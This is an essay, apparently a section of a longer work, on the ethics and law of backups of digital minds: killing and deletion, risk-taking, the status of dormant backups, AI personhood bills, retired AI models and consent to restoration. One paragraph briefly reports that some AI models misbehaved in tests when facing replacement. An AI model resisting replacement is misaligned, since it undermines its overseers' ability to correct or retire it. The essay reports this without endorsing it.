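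A reader of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* answers that the restored Shriya should be punished, because letting her off would allow people to commit a crime, destroy themselves and carry on as innocent successors. If she had made many copies, he would accept dividing the punishment among them. His argument is a good reason to punish someone who planned to escape this way. It is weaker if she died by accident, because people rarely plan crimes around accidents, but courts could not always tell whether a death was planned.

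If the July Shriya was someone else, as she argues, then the wages earned that month belonged to someone else too. A reasonable rule for money is that whoever takes the earnings from the lost interval also takes the debts, much as an estate pays its debts before the heirs receive anything. Prison is harder to justify, because a woman who doesn't remember a crime can neither regret it nor explain it.

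In another variation, the restored Shriya becomes severely depressed and kills herself so that someone can restore her from a backup made before the depression. Schwitzgebel asks whether this is suicide. Her death and restoration resemble a drastic treatment that erases memories. But the treatment would fail if her job or marriage had caused the depression, and she would return to it without knowing that it had made her depressed.

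### Killing, deleting and rescuing

Someone who thinks death is bad because of the lost future can estimate how bad a killing is for Ada. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that a future matters less to a person the weaker their psychological ties to it. In the earlier rough model, 5% of a person changes each year. If Ada had 50 good years ahead, a five-month gap would weaken her ties to them by about 2%, which would be as bad as losing one of those years. A ten-year gap would be as bad as losing 20 years, and a thirty-year gap as bad as losing 39.

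Someone who thinks that people have a right not to be killed would object to a killing however recent the victim's backup was. Suppose a man painlessly kills Ada every evening for a year and restores her each time from the same morning's backup. She loses one day each time and never notices. If only pleasant experience matters, he has done nothing wrong, since she has had 365 pleasant days. But he has taken a year of her life and decided for her that she would keep nothing from it. Ada's case is good evidence that lost experience is not the only thing wrong with killing. BioEdge raises a related question about emulated animals, asking whether people who kept deleting copies would be respecting the software's dignity. A court might compare the killer of someone with a fresh backup to an attempted murderer whose victim was saved by surgeons.

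Aaronson offers a third account, which opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. On this account, deleting an emulation that has other copies is "at worst like property damage", while deleting the last copy should count as murder because society loses something unique. We can apply this account without knowing whether emulations are conscious, which is an advantage. But if Ada spent the four days after her backup working out a proof, killing her destroys the proof, so by Aaronson's principle the harm lies between property damage and murder.

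*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that in some systems, restoring an earlier state could end one unique causal history and begin another that carries only a reconstruction of the past. On the stronger version of its theory, the first system's experience might not survive either. In that case, having a backup would do little to excuse killing the system, though the paper treats the theory as uncertain.

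In Schwitzgebel's next case, Dr. Evil deletes Shriya's backup, but she never needs it and nobody finds out. He has surely wronged her by putting her at risk, but it is unclear how badly. If she had no other backup and a 1% chance of being destroyed before the next one was made, he gave her a 1% chance of permanent death, which on the figures above is an expected loss of six months of life. If she had three other backups at separate sites, the added risk would be tiny. On a rights view, he wronged her in both cases, like someone who secretly empties the fire extinguisher in her kitchen. On Aaronson's account, almost nothing unique is lost, because the running Shriya still has nearly everything that was in the file.

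Finally, firefighters in a neighbourhood fire can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and Alaleh, whose backups are seven months old. Schwitzgebel thinks they should probably save the humans, but he is less sure if the backups are ten years old. In the rough model, someone restored after a seven-month gap loses 3% of a future. If losses add up and everyone has the same number of years ahead, it would take about 34 people like Shriya to outweigh one person with no backup. With ten-year-old backups, it would take three.

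Someone who believes in rights can accept this ranking, because firefighters who save one family do not violate the rights of another. The same person can think that killing Shriya is a grave crime and that firefighters should rescue humans first.

### A billion lost intervals

If a software attack left only the unplugged vault copies described earlier, people would lose an average of 87 days. For a billion people, that is 238 million years, or about three million lives of 80 years. Philosophers disagree about whether such sums mean anything. Hardly anyone would let a person die to spare a billion others a headache, which suggests that small losses do not always add up to a large one. Some philosophers add up smaller losses to weigh against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in seriousness. On that view, a billion losses of 87 days might not outweigh a single death, but a billion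 losses of ten years could.

The sum also leaves out losses that people share. If the digital population grew by 1% a year, about 2.4 million of the billion would have been created in those 87 days and would die permanently, because the vault would hold no copy of them. Their parents would wake up with no memory of them, and might learn about them only from a register of births.

If only Ada loses a week, a friend she made that week can introduce himself again. If he loses the week too, they may never meet again. A novel written after the backup could survive as a file, but its author would not remember writing it. A surgical team would have to relearn any technique it had perfected since then. If two cities had ended a long feud after the backup, their people would be restored still hating each other, and a copy of the peace treaty might not persuade them to stop.

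### Centuries without noticing

A dormant person does not experience the wait. Nagel says that a person frozen for three hundred years could experience the gap as no more than a sharp break, and that it would be inappropriate to pity people who were "temporarily out of circulation". The surgical patients mentioned earlier, whose brain activity stops when they are cooled, go through a short period of dormancy. According to *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, they technically meet most of the legal requirements for death during it.

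Most of the drawbacks Nagel lists, such as the deaths of family and friends, would disappear if everybody woke at the same time. But if mass restoration took 17 years, as in the earlier example, a woman restored in the second year would be 15 years older by the time her husband was restored in the last.

The length of the gap before a person is restored seems to do little harm in itself, provided that the person does return. But dormant people can be harmed without noticing. Nagel argues that a man is unlucky if his friends betray him behind his back, even if he never finds out. A custodian could betray dormant people in the same way, for instance by selling copies of them. A longer gap also makes it more likely that the person never returns. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of losing every copy of someone, the chance over three hundred years would be about 26%.

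### Recklessness

Schwitzgebel suggests that having a backup may be why Shriya was willing to parachute. If each jump carries a one in 100,000 chance of death, someone with 50 years ahead and no backup has an expected loss of about four and a half hours of life per jump. In a rough model, a five-month-old backup reduces this to less than six minutes. Shriya could jump 47 times before her expected loss matched that of a single jump without a backup.

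People do not usually cancel out all of a safety improvement by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars had done so by driving more dangerously, but in a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives and saw no significant sign of riskier driving. Backups would probably still save many lives, but a pilot who took more risks because she had one would also endanger passengers who did not.

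Another of Schwitzgebel's readers points out that restored people may also repeat the mistake that killed them, because they do not remember it. Shriya might book another jump with the same faulty parachute unless somebody warned her.

Scientists might want to rely on backups to run lethal experiments. Live Science reports that it remains an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for one if a backup will replace it. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, although Sandberg notes that ideas about unacceptable risk have changed before. The volunteer restored from the backup will not remember the experiment, but another version of her will have gone through all of it.

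States pose a greater danger. Suppose a government expects to gain 5 units of value from a war and to lose 100 if its rival retaliates. It has no reason to attack if the chance of retaliation is above 5%. If backups cut that loss to 10, the chance must be above 50% to deter it. Even preparing for restoration could alarm a rival. During the Cold War, some strategists feared that large civil defence programmes would look like preparation for a first strike, and a country that suddenly backed up its whole population might raise the same fear.

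One reply is that some loss is certain. A country that lost a nuclear exchange would lose the months since its last backups, its cities and everyone without a backup, and its leaders might be restored under a foreign government. The enemy could also re-establish deterrence by threatening the vaults that hold the backups. That might prevent war, but if deterrence failed, the backups would be among the first targets.

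The reply weakens the worry about recklessness but does not remove it. If backups saved 90% of the people a war would otherwise kill permanently, wars would have to become ten times as frequent to cause as many permanent deaths. But people without backups would be worse off from the first additional war.

### Those who die for good

In a society with backups, the people who still died permanently would mostly be biological humans and digital people too poor to pay for backups. Schwitzgebel asks whether a health service should spend more on humans for this reason. He notes that if it always did, being impossible to restore would become a kind of privilege, and AI persons would not have fully equal rights.

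Hospitals already give priority to patients who will die without treatment over those who will recover anyway, and a similar rule could favour people without backups. Most of them would gladly exchange this priority for a backup. But the rule would also reward people who could have made a backup and chose not to. A hospital could treat these people as if they had one, though this would penalize those who refuse backups for religious reasons.

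Biological people could also lose priority. If Shriya could expect to live a thousand years, she would lose the equivalent of about 30 years from a seven-month gap, almost as much as a human of 50 loses by dying. A planner who only added up years might therefore save her first. Nagel thinks that Keats lost more by dying at 24 than Tolstoy did at 82, but that this does not make Tolstoy's death insignificant. Governments might also neglect hospitals and shelters once most voters could rely on vaults, and employers might give dangerous, well-paid jobs only to people they could restore.

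*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* raises the question of whether the state should subsidize backups for poorer digital people. At the tape prices given earlier, one copy of a petabyte image costs about $5,600. If 1% of digital people lost their running copies each year, giving one copy to each of a hundred people without backups would cost $560,000 and prevent about one permanent death in the first year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. Subsidizing backups would not help biological people, because the only known way to map a brain in enough detail destroys it.

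## The moral and legal status of a backup that is not running

In the month between the fire and her restoration, Ada exists only as a file in her custodian's vault. If the custodian deleted the file, she would feel nothing, but she would never come back. Whether this would be killing her, destroying her remains or just erasing data depends on what a dormant backup is. No court has had to decide, so the best guide is how people treat other things they store in the hope of life later.

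### A thing, remains, a patient or an embryo

The law could treat a backup simply as property. This works well while Ada is running, since her custodian regularly deletes old copies and nobody thinks she dies each time. It works badly after the fire, when only the last copy can bring her back. It also lets the owner run the copy at will. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a brain emulation named Emma, who does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap after a nice holiday. Her developer therefore keeps restarting her from a saved copy of that state. Running the saved state harms Emma, though storing it does not, so a rule that covered only deletion would not protect her.

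Like a backup that is not running, human remains cannot feel anything, but the law protects them from indignity and often enforces what the dead person wanted done with them. The same treatment suits a backup whose original has died. Unlike a corpse, though, the backup may have a very good chance of waking up, and deleting its last copy would end that chance.

A patient under deep anaesthesia has no experiences and depends on other people to wake up, yet killing that patient is still murder. A digital mind's inactive backup likewise holds its memories, its plans and its wish to go on living. The comparison fails when the original is alive and well, because the same person cannot be unconscious and awake at the same time. Another difference is that a digital mind may have several backups, whereas a patient has only one body.

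Frozen embryos resemble backups in how people handle them. Clinics store them inactive, and each could become a person if someone provided what it needs to develop. *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (Piatt and Goldsmith 2024) explains that clinics usually create several because some will fail to implant or will miscarry. Most embryos in storage are therefore spares. But an embryo has never had a life to return to, and each one would become a different person. A new artificial mind that engineers saved before ever running it is much more like a frozen embryo than Ada is.

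### Whether a dormant mind can have interests

The case for treating every dormant backup as a thing is short:

1. Only a being that has experiences can have interests.
2. A dormant backup has no experiences.
3. Therefore it has no interests, and nobody can wrong it by deleting it.

The legal scholar Jessica Berg, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, uses a similar argument about embryos. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, summarizes it as holding that an entity must be sentient or consciously aware to have a stake in its own survival. Premise 1 is too strong if it requires experience at this moment, because it would leave the anaesthetized patient with no interests. If it requires only the capacity for experience, the defender has to explain why the patient has that capacity and the file does not. The file's need for a machine is not enough to distinguish them,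 because the surgical patients mentioned earlier, whose brain activity stops when they are cooled, also need machines and other people to regain consciousness.

The argument on the other side starts from the patient:

1. A person who is unconscious keeps a claim to wake, because they have lived and their brain still holds their wishes for the future.
2. Ada lived, and her backup still holds her wishes for the future.
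3. The woman who would wake from the backup would be Ada.
4. Therefore Ada keeps a claim to wake.

Premise 3 is the weak one because philosophers disagree about whether restoration is survival. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that it is should give Ada's claim some weight, but less than a patient's. Even if she has the claim, it has limits. Doctors may stop treating a patient who will never wake, and a custodian could argue that it is likewise permissible to stop preserving an image that nobody will ever be able to run.

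A defender of every dormant mind might instead appeal to potential and say that whatever would be a person if run has a claim to be run. This implies too much, because an engineer could make a million copies of a mind image in an afternoon, changing one number each time, and would then be obliged to run them all. People who believe that embryos are persons can reply that an embryo develops by its own nature and a file does not. That difference is real for an embryo in the womb but harder to apply to a frozen one, which does not develop until someone thaws and implants it. Those who hold this view can still say that a frozen embryo is already a living human organism.

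The arguments give different answers for different backups:

| Backup | Only experience counts | A past life gives a claim to wake | Potential counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is still running | No claim of its own, but deleting it puts her at risk | Ada's claim, which she already enjoys | A second person is waiting |
| Ada is dead | No claim | A claim to restoration | A claim to restoration |
| An artificial mind that nobody has run | No claim | No claim | A claim to be started |
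| Ten identical copies of dead Ada | No claim | One claim | Ten claims |

The view in the middle column gives the most sensible answers. It explains why the same file matters more after the fire than before it, and why a custodian who deletes seven of the ten copies has only made Ada less safe. It also covers a scan of a dead human brain that has never been run as software, because the scan belongs to someone who lived. An artificial mind is harder to place if its makers ran it for ten minutes to test it. They may have started a life without meaning to, but ten minutes of experience is a weak basis for a claim to centuries of storage.

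### Frozen embryos in Alabama

Three couples sued a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, after a patient wandered into its storage area and accidentally destroyed several frozen embryos. On 16 February 2024 the state's supreme court ruled 7–2 in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* that they could proceed under the Wrongful Death of a Minor Act, because the law's plain language covered frozen embryos. According to the Federalist Society, the court added that an amendment to the state constitution protecting unborn life would settle any doubt.

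Three large clinics stopped treatment at once for fear of lawsuits. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, two bills would have removed embryos outside the womb from the definition of a child, while others gave providers immunity. Legislators passed one of the immunity bills, and Governor Kay Ivey signed it in early March, calling it a "short-term measure" (Fortune, 2024). So embryos in Alabama freezers are still children under the wrongful death law, but the clinics that store them are largely protected from lawsuits for destroying them.

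The courts let the ruling stand. On 3 May, the Alabama Supreme Court refused to rehear *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C* (2024). Justice Sellers dissented, objecting that the decision had sweeping effects on people who had no part in the case and no chance to speak. The US Supreme Court declined the clinic's appeal in October (Alabama Public Radio, *U.S. Supreme Court says no to Alabama IVF appeal*, 2024). The couples had also challenged the immunity law, according to Newsday, but two of them dropped their suit. A court dismissed the last one that December at the plaintiffs' request (Alabama Political Reporter, 2024), and no jury ever decided what the loss was worth.

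If a similar rule counted every stored copy as a person, a custodian who replaced Monday's file with Tuesday's would have caused a death, as would one who lost a tape. Custodians would stop, as the clinics did. Ada would then have fewer copies, or none, and a rule meant to protect dormant minds would cause more of them to die for good. A rule that protected Ada's single claim would let the custodian delete surplus files and punish only the loss of the last copy.

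### Cryonics patients in court

American law treats people in cryonic storage as dead. In 1992 a California appeal court ruled that the state's health department could not refuse to process the paperwork for members of Alcor, a cryonics organization, just because it did not recognize cryonic storage as a way to handle a body. The ruling made the practice safer, but it protected the patients only as lawfully stored remains.

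In another California case that year, Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, wanted technicians to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his memories. The appeal court refused, finding no constitutional right to help with ending his life. The same procedure would have been allowed after his heart stopped.

After a person dies, courts may enforce their wishes over their family's objections. Orville Richardson had arranged for Alcor to preserve his head, but when he died in Iowa in 2009, his brother and sister had him buried. In 2010 the state's court of appeals held that his donation to Alcor was binding and ordered them to cooperate in exhuming him. The law let Richardson decide what happened to his body, much as it lets people leave their organs to a hospital. It gave him no right to continued storage, and when early patients thawed at Chatsworth, the damages went to their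 relatives.

A court that followed these cases would probably treat Ada's backup as the remains or property of a dead woman, with instructions attached. Those instructions could protect her quite well as long as her money lasted, but they would not make deleting her a homicide.

### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Ada may have a more basic problem, because some states would not count her as a person even while she is running. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states that have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal status, and in some cases to declare that they are not conscious. Four had enacted such bills by September 2026. The table lists those laws and the best-documented of the other bills.

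| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, under challenge in court as of June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then stalled |
| Ohio | In a House committee |
| Wisconsin | Committee hearing in February 2026, with no vote recorded |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Introduced but not enacted |
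| Kentucky | A lawmaker has requested a bill for 2027 |

The sponsor of Oklahoma's measure hopes to bring back some of his ideas on AI, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's measure, arguing that the legislature has intruded on the powers of the courts. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these measures expires or requires a review if the science changes.

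Some of the wording would also cover an emulated human, although the legislators were thinking of chatbots, rivers and animals. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarizes the Tennessee law as excluding any AI, algorithm, software program, computer hardware or machine from the word "person", and Ada is a software program. Idaho's law also denies personhood to inanimate objects, which would plausibly include a backup tape in a vault. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from owning property. If a court decided that Ada was an AI system, she could not own her backup or the money set aside to store it.

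Supporters of these laws reasonably worry that companies will blame their software for harm the companies caused. Kalantry shares this worry and concludes that today's AI should not be a legal person. She also notes that Idaho and Utah treat embryos as persons because they are genetically human, yet also recognize corporations as persons, though they are not genetically human. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems exist as swarms. AI Frontiers adds that a company could copy an AI system to create huge numbers of voters.

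The liability worry hardly applies to a dormant mind, which cannot crash a car. The worry about copies is stronger, since storing a voter costs less than running one, but it justifies withholding votes from dormant minds, not letting people delete or sell them. Berg's theory allows limited legal personhood for something that is not a living human if this serves the interests of people and society, as it does for corporations. Under this theory, a dead woman's backup could have only the right to have a guardian sue a careless custodian. Where the law forbids even this limited personhood, a state could still impose duties on custodians, just as it punishes people who mistreat corpses without treating corpses as legal persons.

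### Retired AI models

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every model that it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. The company's reasons were that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, that users grow attached to particular models, and that researchers may want to study old ones. It also cited the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, which it called its most speculative reason.

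In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more support to users who would miss it. Anthropic did both, at least in pilot form. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the newsletter the company set up for it and says that paying users can still talk to the model. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models, because the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number.

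In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the policy as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back within days after users complained, which restored access but did not commit the company to preserving anything. Publishing a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, has a similar effect to a preservation promise because other people keep copies.

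Sceptics think the policy protects nobody. One whom Mowshowitz quotes calls current models a "stateless bag of floating point numbers" and says companies already copy and kill them a billion times a day. A reply on Mowshowitz's page compares the models to people with permanent amnesia, who plainly still matter. The comparison shows that poor memory does not rule out moral status, but not that the models have any. The sceptic is right that the policy protects no individual, though, if the individual in a language model is the running instance with its notes, as seemed most plausible for Clio. Keeping the weights would then save what all the instances have in common but not the instances themselves.

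The promise also lasts only as long as the company, though a trust like the one that holds Alcor's storage money could outlive the company. The policy doesn't show what a developer would do if preservation were expensive. Three tape copies of a model with a terabyte of weights cost about $17, but Ada is a thousand times larger than that model.

### What a custodian would owe

| If the backup is like | Who may delete it | How long to keep it | Who pays |
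|---|---|---|---|
| A thing | Its owner | As long as the owner likes | The owner |
| Remains | Whoever carries out the dead person's wishes | As long as the wishes say and the money lasts | The estate |
| A patient | Nobody, while restoration is still possible | Until restoration | The person's savings or insurance, then the public |
| An embryo | The people who had it made | A fixed term that they can renew | The people who had it made |

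If a custodian keeps three tape copies of Ada's petabyte and replaces them every ten years, the tapes alone cost about $1,700 a year at the earlier prices. A fund that earns 2% above inflation would need $84,000 to pay for them forever, or $14,000 if storage became 10% cheaper every year. Doing the same for a billion dead people with no savings would cost the public about $1.7 trillion a year at today's prices.

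Two copies would cost a third less than three and, assuming the same 1% yearly risk to each copy as before, would have a 99% chance of lasting a century. A third copy would remove almost all of the remaining risk but add more than $500 billion a year in costs for a population of that size. Giving everyone two good copies seems better than giving three only to people who can pay.

How much the public should spend depends on how likely the claim is to be real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that deleting Ada is as bad as letting her die, and a 5% chance that anyone would ever restore her. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, keeping her is worth about $65,000. That would pay for storing two copies at today's prices, which requires a fund of $56,000. An artificial mind the size of Clio costs so little to store that almost any chance that deleting it is wrong would justify keeping it.

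Some people will stop paying for storage, or die with nobody left to pay for them. Fertility clinics have faced this problem for decades. In August 1996, British clinics destroyed about 3,300 frozen embryos whose legal storage limit had run out, because the couples had not agreed to an extension. Britain now allows storage for up to 55 years if the people concerned renew their consent every ten. That rule would defeat the purpose of Ada's backup. A couple who don't reply may have lost interest in their embryos, but Ada would fail to renew because she had died, which is exactly when she would need the backup.

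Commercial storage law would be worse. In most American states, the owner of a storage facility can auction the contents of a locker when the customer stops paying. If the contents were Ada, the highest bidder might be someone who wanted a thousand copies of a skilled worker. Ada could also be sold if the custodian went bankrupt. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the assets for sale included the genetic data of about 15 million customers.

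No one should ever gain the right to run an image because a bill went unpaid. Splitting the decryption key among several custodians already helps, because whoever buys the tapes gets only encrypted data. But a bankrupt company would be tempted to delete a file that it must pay to store and cannot sell. A law against selling abandoned minds would therefore have to name a public archive that must accept them, and fund it. The archive could delete surplus copies and minds that nobody had ever run, and keep two sealed copies of everyone who had lived.

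## Consent to being restored

An archive could keep Ada's sealed copies for centuries without knowing whether she wants anyone to open them. She can settle this in advance with a restoration directive, a statement of whether, when and how custodians should restore her.

| Question | What Ada might write | The risk if she leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Yes, unless all my family are gone for good | Strangers decide for her |
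| When | Within 50 years, or once my husband is running | She wakes alone after three centuries |
| How many copies | One at a time | An employer starts a thousand of her |
| On what hardware | At normal speed, with a body I can control | She runs so slowly that years pass in what feels like a week |
| Under whose rule | Never under the government I fled | That government restores her |
| With what right to stop | I may stop at any time, and nobody may restart me | She cannot leave |

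### Agreeing to storage

Someone who agrees to storage has not agreed to restoration. In the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* of Alcor, a cryonics organization, members choose whether Alcor preserves the whole body or only the head, whether it should go ahead if no brain tissue survives, and who receives any leftover money, but not when or how anyone may revive them. Under its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor promises a good-faith effort to follow members' choices but keeps the final say, and it may stop preserving people regardless of their stated preferences. It also admits that it cannot tell how future laws will control revival. Members can cancel by sending a letter that they and two witnesses have signed, but they cannot do this once they are in storage.

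Cryonics members at least know that the purpose of storage is revival. Ada may have bought her backup only to protect herself from fires. If so, she almost certainly agreed to wake up a month later in the same city, among her friends, but it is much less clear that she agreed to wake up in 300 years under a foreign government.

*(Re)animating the ancestors* (Sparrow and Zhang 2025) discusses a related question, whether people need permission to make a talking avatar of a dead relative. People put a dead parent's photograph on the mantelpiece without asking permission, so perhaps they need none for an avatar. One reply is that the parent presumably agreed to the photograph while alive, whereas someone makes the avatar after the parent's death. Ada likewise agreed to her backup when it was made, but her restoration, like the avatar, happens when she can no longer object.

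### Problems that only backups have

Ada's directive may be newer than her backup. Suppose she backs up on Sunday, signs a refusal on Wednesday and dies in a fire on Thursday. If the custodian restored her, she would not remember the refusal and would probably be glad to be alive. The custodian should still leave her dormant, because the refusal was her last decision and she knew more when she made it than she did on Sunday.

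The reverse case is harder. If Ada firmly opposed restoration on Sunday and agreed to it on Wednesday, the restored Ada would be living with a choice she remembers rejecting. A custodian could avoid most such cases by making a new backup as soon as anyone signs a directive, but vault copies are harder to update. If people revise their directives once every ten years on average, and the vault copies are 87 days old, as in the earlier example, about 2.4% of people will have revised their directives since their copy was made, or 24 million in a population of a billion.

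Informed consent is also difficult, because nobody can describe the world of 2300 to Ada as a surgeon can describe the risks of an operation. She can instead set conditions, such as having her husband there, and name an executor to judge the cases she did not foresee. Sparrow and Zhang ask whether an executor can validly consent for the dead. Over three centuries, the executor would also need about ten generations of successors, most of whom would never have met her.

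Ada should also avoid naming a successor who would profit from waking her. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, a law review article on digital re-creations, describes how the comedian Robin Williams put the rights to his name and likeness in a trust and barred commercial use for 25 years after his death. The rights then pass to a charity he founded. The article reports experts' doubts that this will prevent later exploitation, because the charity has its own duties to consider.

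Finally, someone could use one consent to start many copies. Each of a thousand copies of Ada would remember signing the directive. But she agreed to go on with her life, which is very different from sharing her husband and job with 999 other copies. Unless she wrote otherwise, custodians should take her consent to cover one running copy. They could keep a shared register to check that no other copy is already running.

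### What the dementia debate implies

Philosophers and doctors have long argued about how much a person's earlier wishes should count once they can no longer confirm them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He argued that if she had signed a directive before her illness refusing lifesaving treatment in that condition, doctors should respect it. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a whole life go well. He thought Margo could judge her critical interests only before her illness.

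The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should attend to the woman in front of them, who enjoys her life. She also argued that people signing directives know too little about what their illness will be like, and that enforcing the directives takes away their chance to change their minds.

Dworkin's and Dresser's views both support following Ada's refusal while she is dormant. She has no present enjoyment for Dresser to protect, and her directive is the best evidence of her critical interests. Both support listening to Ada once she is awake, because she can again judge her life as a whole. The views conflict when the directive is newer than the backup. Dworkin's view favours following Ada's latest judgment, while Dresser's favours asking how life would go for the woman who wakes. Dresser's point about ignorance is stronger for restoration than for dementia, since doctors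 can at least show people what dementia is like.

A Dutch case tested how much a written request can justify. In 2016 a doctor in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on a directive she had written earlier. According to The Tablet (2020), the woman resisted, and the doctor put a sedative in her coffee. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, write that a review committee and a disciplinary court had concerns about the directive's wording and the doctor's failure to communicate with the patient and get oral confirmation. A criminal court acquitted the doctor in 2019.

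The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that result in April 2020. Its *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains that doctors may act on a written request for euthanasia only if every other legal requirement is met, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. *Dutch court approves euthanasia for people with dementia* (2020), by Alliance VITA, a group that campaigns against euthanasia, quotes a further limit, which applies when the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she described in the directive.

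The ruling supports letting a written directive stand in for Ada's will while she is dormant, even on a matter of life and death. It also implies that a custodian should check whether the situation is the one she had in mind. A refusal to be restored should be easier to follow than the Dutch woman's request, because the custodian only has to leave Ada dormant. *No (true) right to die* notes that people largely accept directives refusing treatment, but that euthanasia based on a directive is much more controversial. In 2022, Dutch doctors performed euthanasia based on a directive for six patients with advanced dementia, compared with 282 patients with dementia who could still ask for euthanasia themselves.

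In a case from 2017, doctors in Miami treated an unconscious 70-year-old man who had "Do Not Resuscitate" and his signature tattooed on his chest. Unsure whether the tattoo was a valid directive, they first decided not to follow it, on the principle of avoiding an irreversible step while uncertain. Ethics consultants advised them to respect it, and staff then found a formal order that agreed with it. The man died without resuscitation. The doctors had reason to be careful, since a patient described in 2012 had gotten a "D.N.R." tattoo after losing a bet and did want resuscitation.

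For a mind stored in a vault, the Miami doctors' principle supports waiting rather than acting. Their patient might have died if they had waited, but Ada can wait for years at little risk, and nobody can undo waking her. Even an unsigned note refusing restoration is therefore a good reason to keep her dormant while staff look for better evidence. The note does not justify deleting her, which is also irreversible.

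### People who left no directive

Most people never write a will, and many would probably never write a restoration directive. Custodians of their backups could presume consent, presume refusal, or wake them briefly and ask.

The closest evidence about what people want comes from the digital re-creation of the dead. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) mentions Sun Kai, who talks every day with an AI avatar of his dead mother. In a survey experiment, researchers asked Americans about a young woman who had died in a car accident and whose friends were considering a similar service. Re-creating her was acceptable to 58% of respondents if she had consented, but to only 3% if she had refused. When nobody knew her wishes, 11% found it acceptable, or 27% if her parents agreed. For themselves, 28% would accept re-creation and 59%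 would not.

The researchers tentatively favoured a rule that bans re-creation without consent. That seems right for avatars, which benefit only the living. *Data After Death* (Elder, 2023) argues that "resurrecting" people treats them as objects, because they can no longer help to tell their own stories. Elder's example is a documentary that used AI to have the dead chef Anthony Bourdain read his own writing aloud. Its makers had his estate's permission but were still widely criticised. Restoring Ada is different, because she would get her life back and could speak for herself.

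The better presumption depends on how many people want to return and on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the share of people without directives who would want restoration, *D* the harm of leaving one of them dormant for good, and *W* the harm of waking someone who did not want it. Presuming consent does less harm if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If the probability that a person would want to be restored is 90%, which seems plausible for people who paid for their own backups, presuming consent is better unless an unwanted waking is more than nine times as bad as permanent dormancy for someone who wanted to be restored. If the probability is 32%, the share among survey respondents who gave a clear answer, presuming consent is better only if such dormancy is more than about twice as bad as an unwanted waking.

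Waking people to ask whether they want to return lets those who say yes stay, but anyone who says no is by then conscious, and respecting her answer means stopping her soon after she wakes. A person's answer may also depend on who asks and what they tell her. A custodian who wanted a yes could restart Ada from the same file until she agreed, just as a thief could restart her until she believed a false story.

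To prevent this, an independent witness should be present, and the custodian should save Ada's state after she answers and, with her permission, delete the older file. If someone woke her later, she would remember saying no. She would also know something about the new world, so her next directive would be better informed.

Some minds, such as a small child or an artificial mind that nobody has run before, cannot give a useful answer even when awake. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that a guardian, such as a review board or an attorney, could consent for a mind that cannot do so itself. A guardian's consent would be a poor substitute for the consent of an adult like Ada.

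| Default | Someone who wants to return | Someone who does not | After a mass catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume consent | Returns | Wakes against her will | Rebuilders can call on everyone, but many wake in a ruined world |
| Presume refusal | Stays dormant, perhaps forever | Stays dormant | Most of a population may never return because they did not fill in a form |
| Wake and ask | Returns after a conversation | Wakes once, briefly | Asking everyone takes too long at first |

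If the surviving machines can run 10,000 people at a time and each conversation takes a day, asking a billion people whether they want to be restored would take 274 years. Custodians should therefore begin with people who signed a consent that covers the situation, and ask the others as capacity grows. For ordinary accidents, presuming consent is the best default, because nearly everyone buys a backup so that they can return to the same city after a month. The case for asking first gets stronger as the gap lengthens and the world becomes less familiar.

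### When survivors need someone who refused

After a catastrophe, survivors may need restored people to repair the power grid or run hospitals. *A Right to Be Left Dead* argues that a right against digital re-creation must yield to the critical interests of the living when necessary. Someone could make the same argument for restoring people without their consent, especially since governments already conscript living people in wartime.

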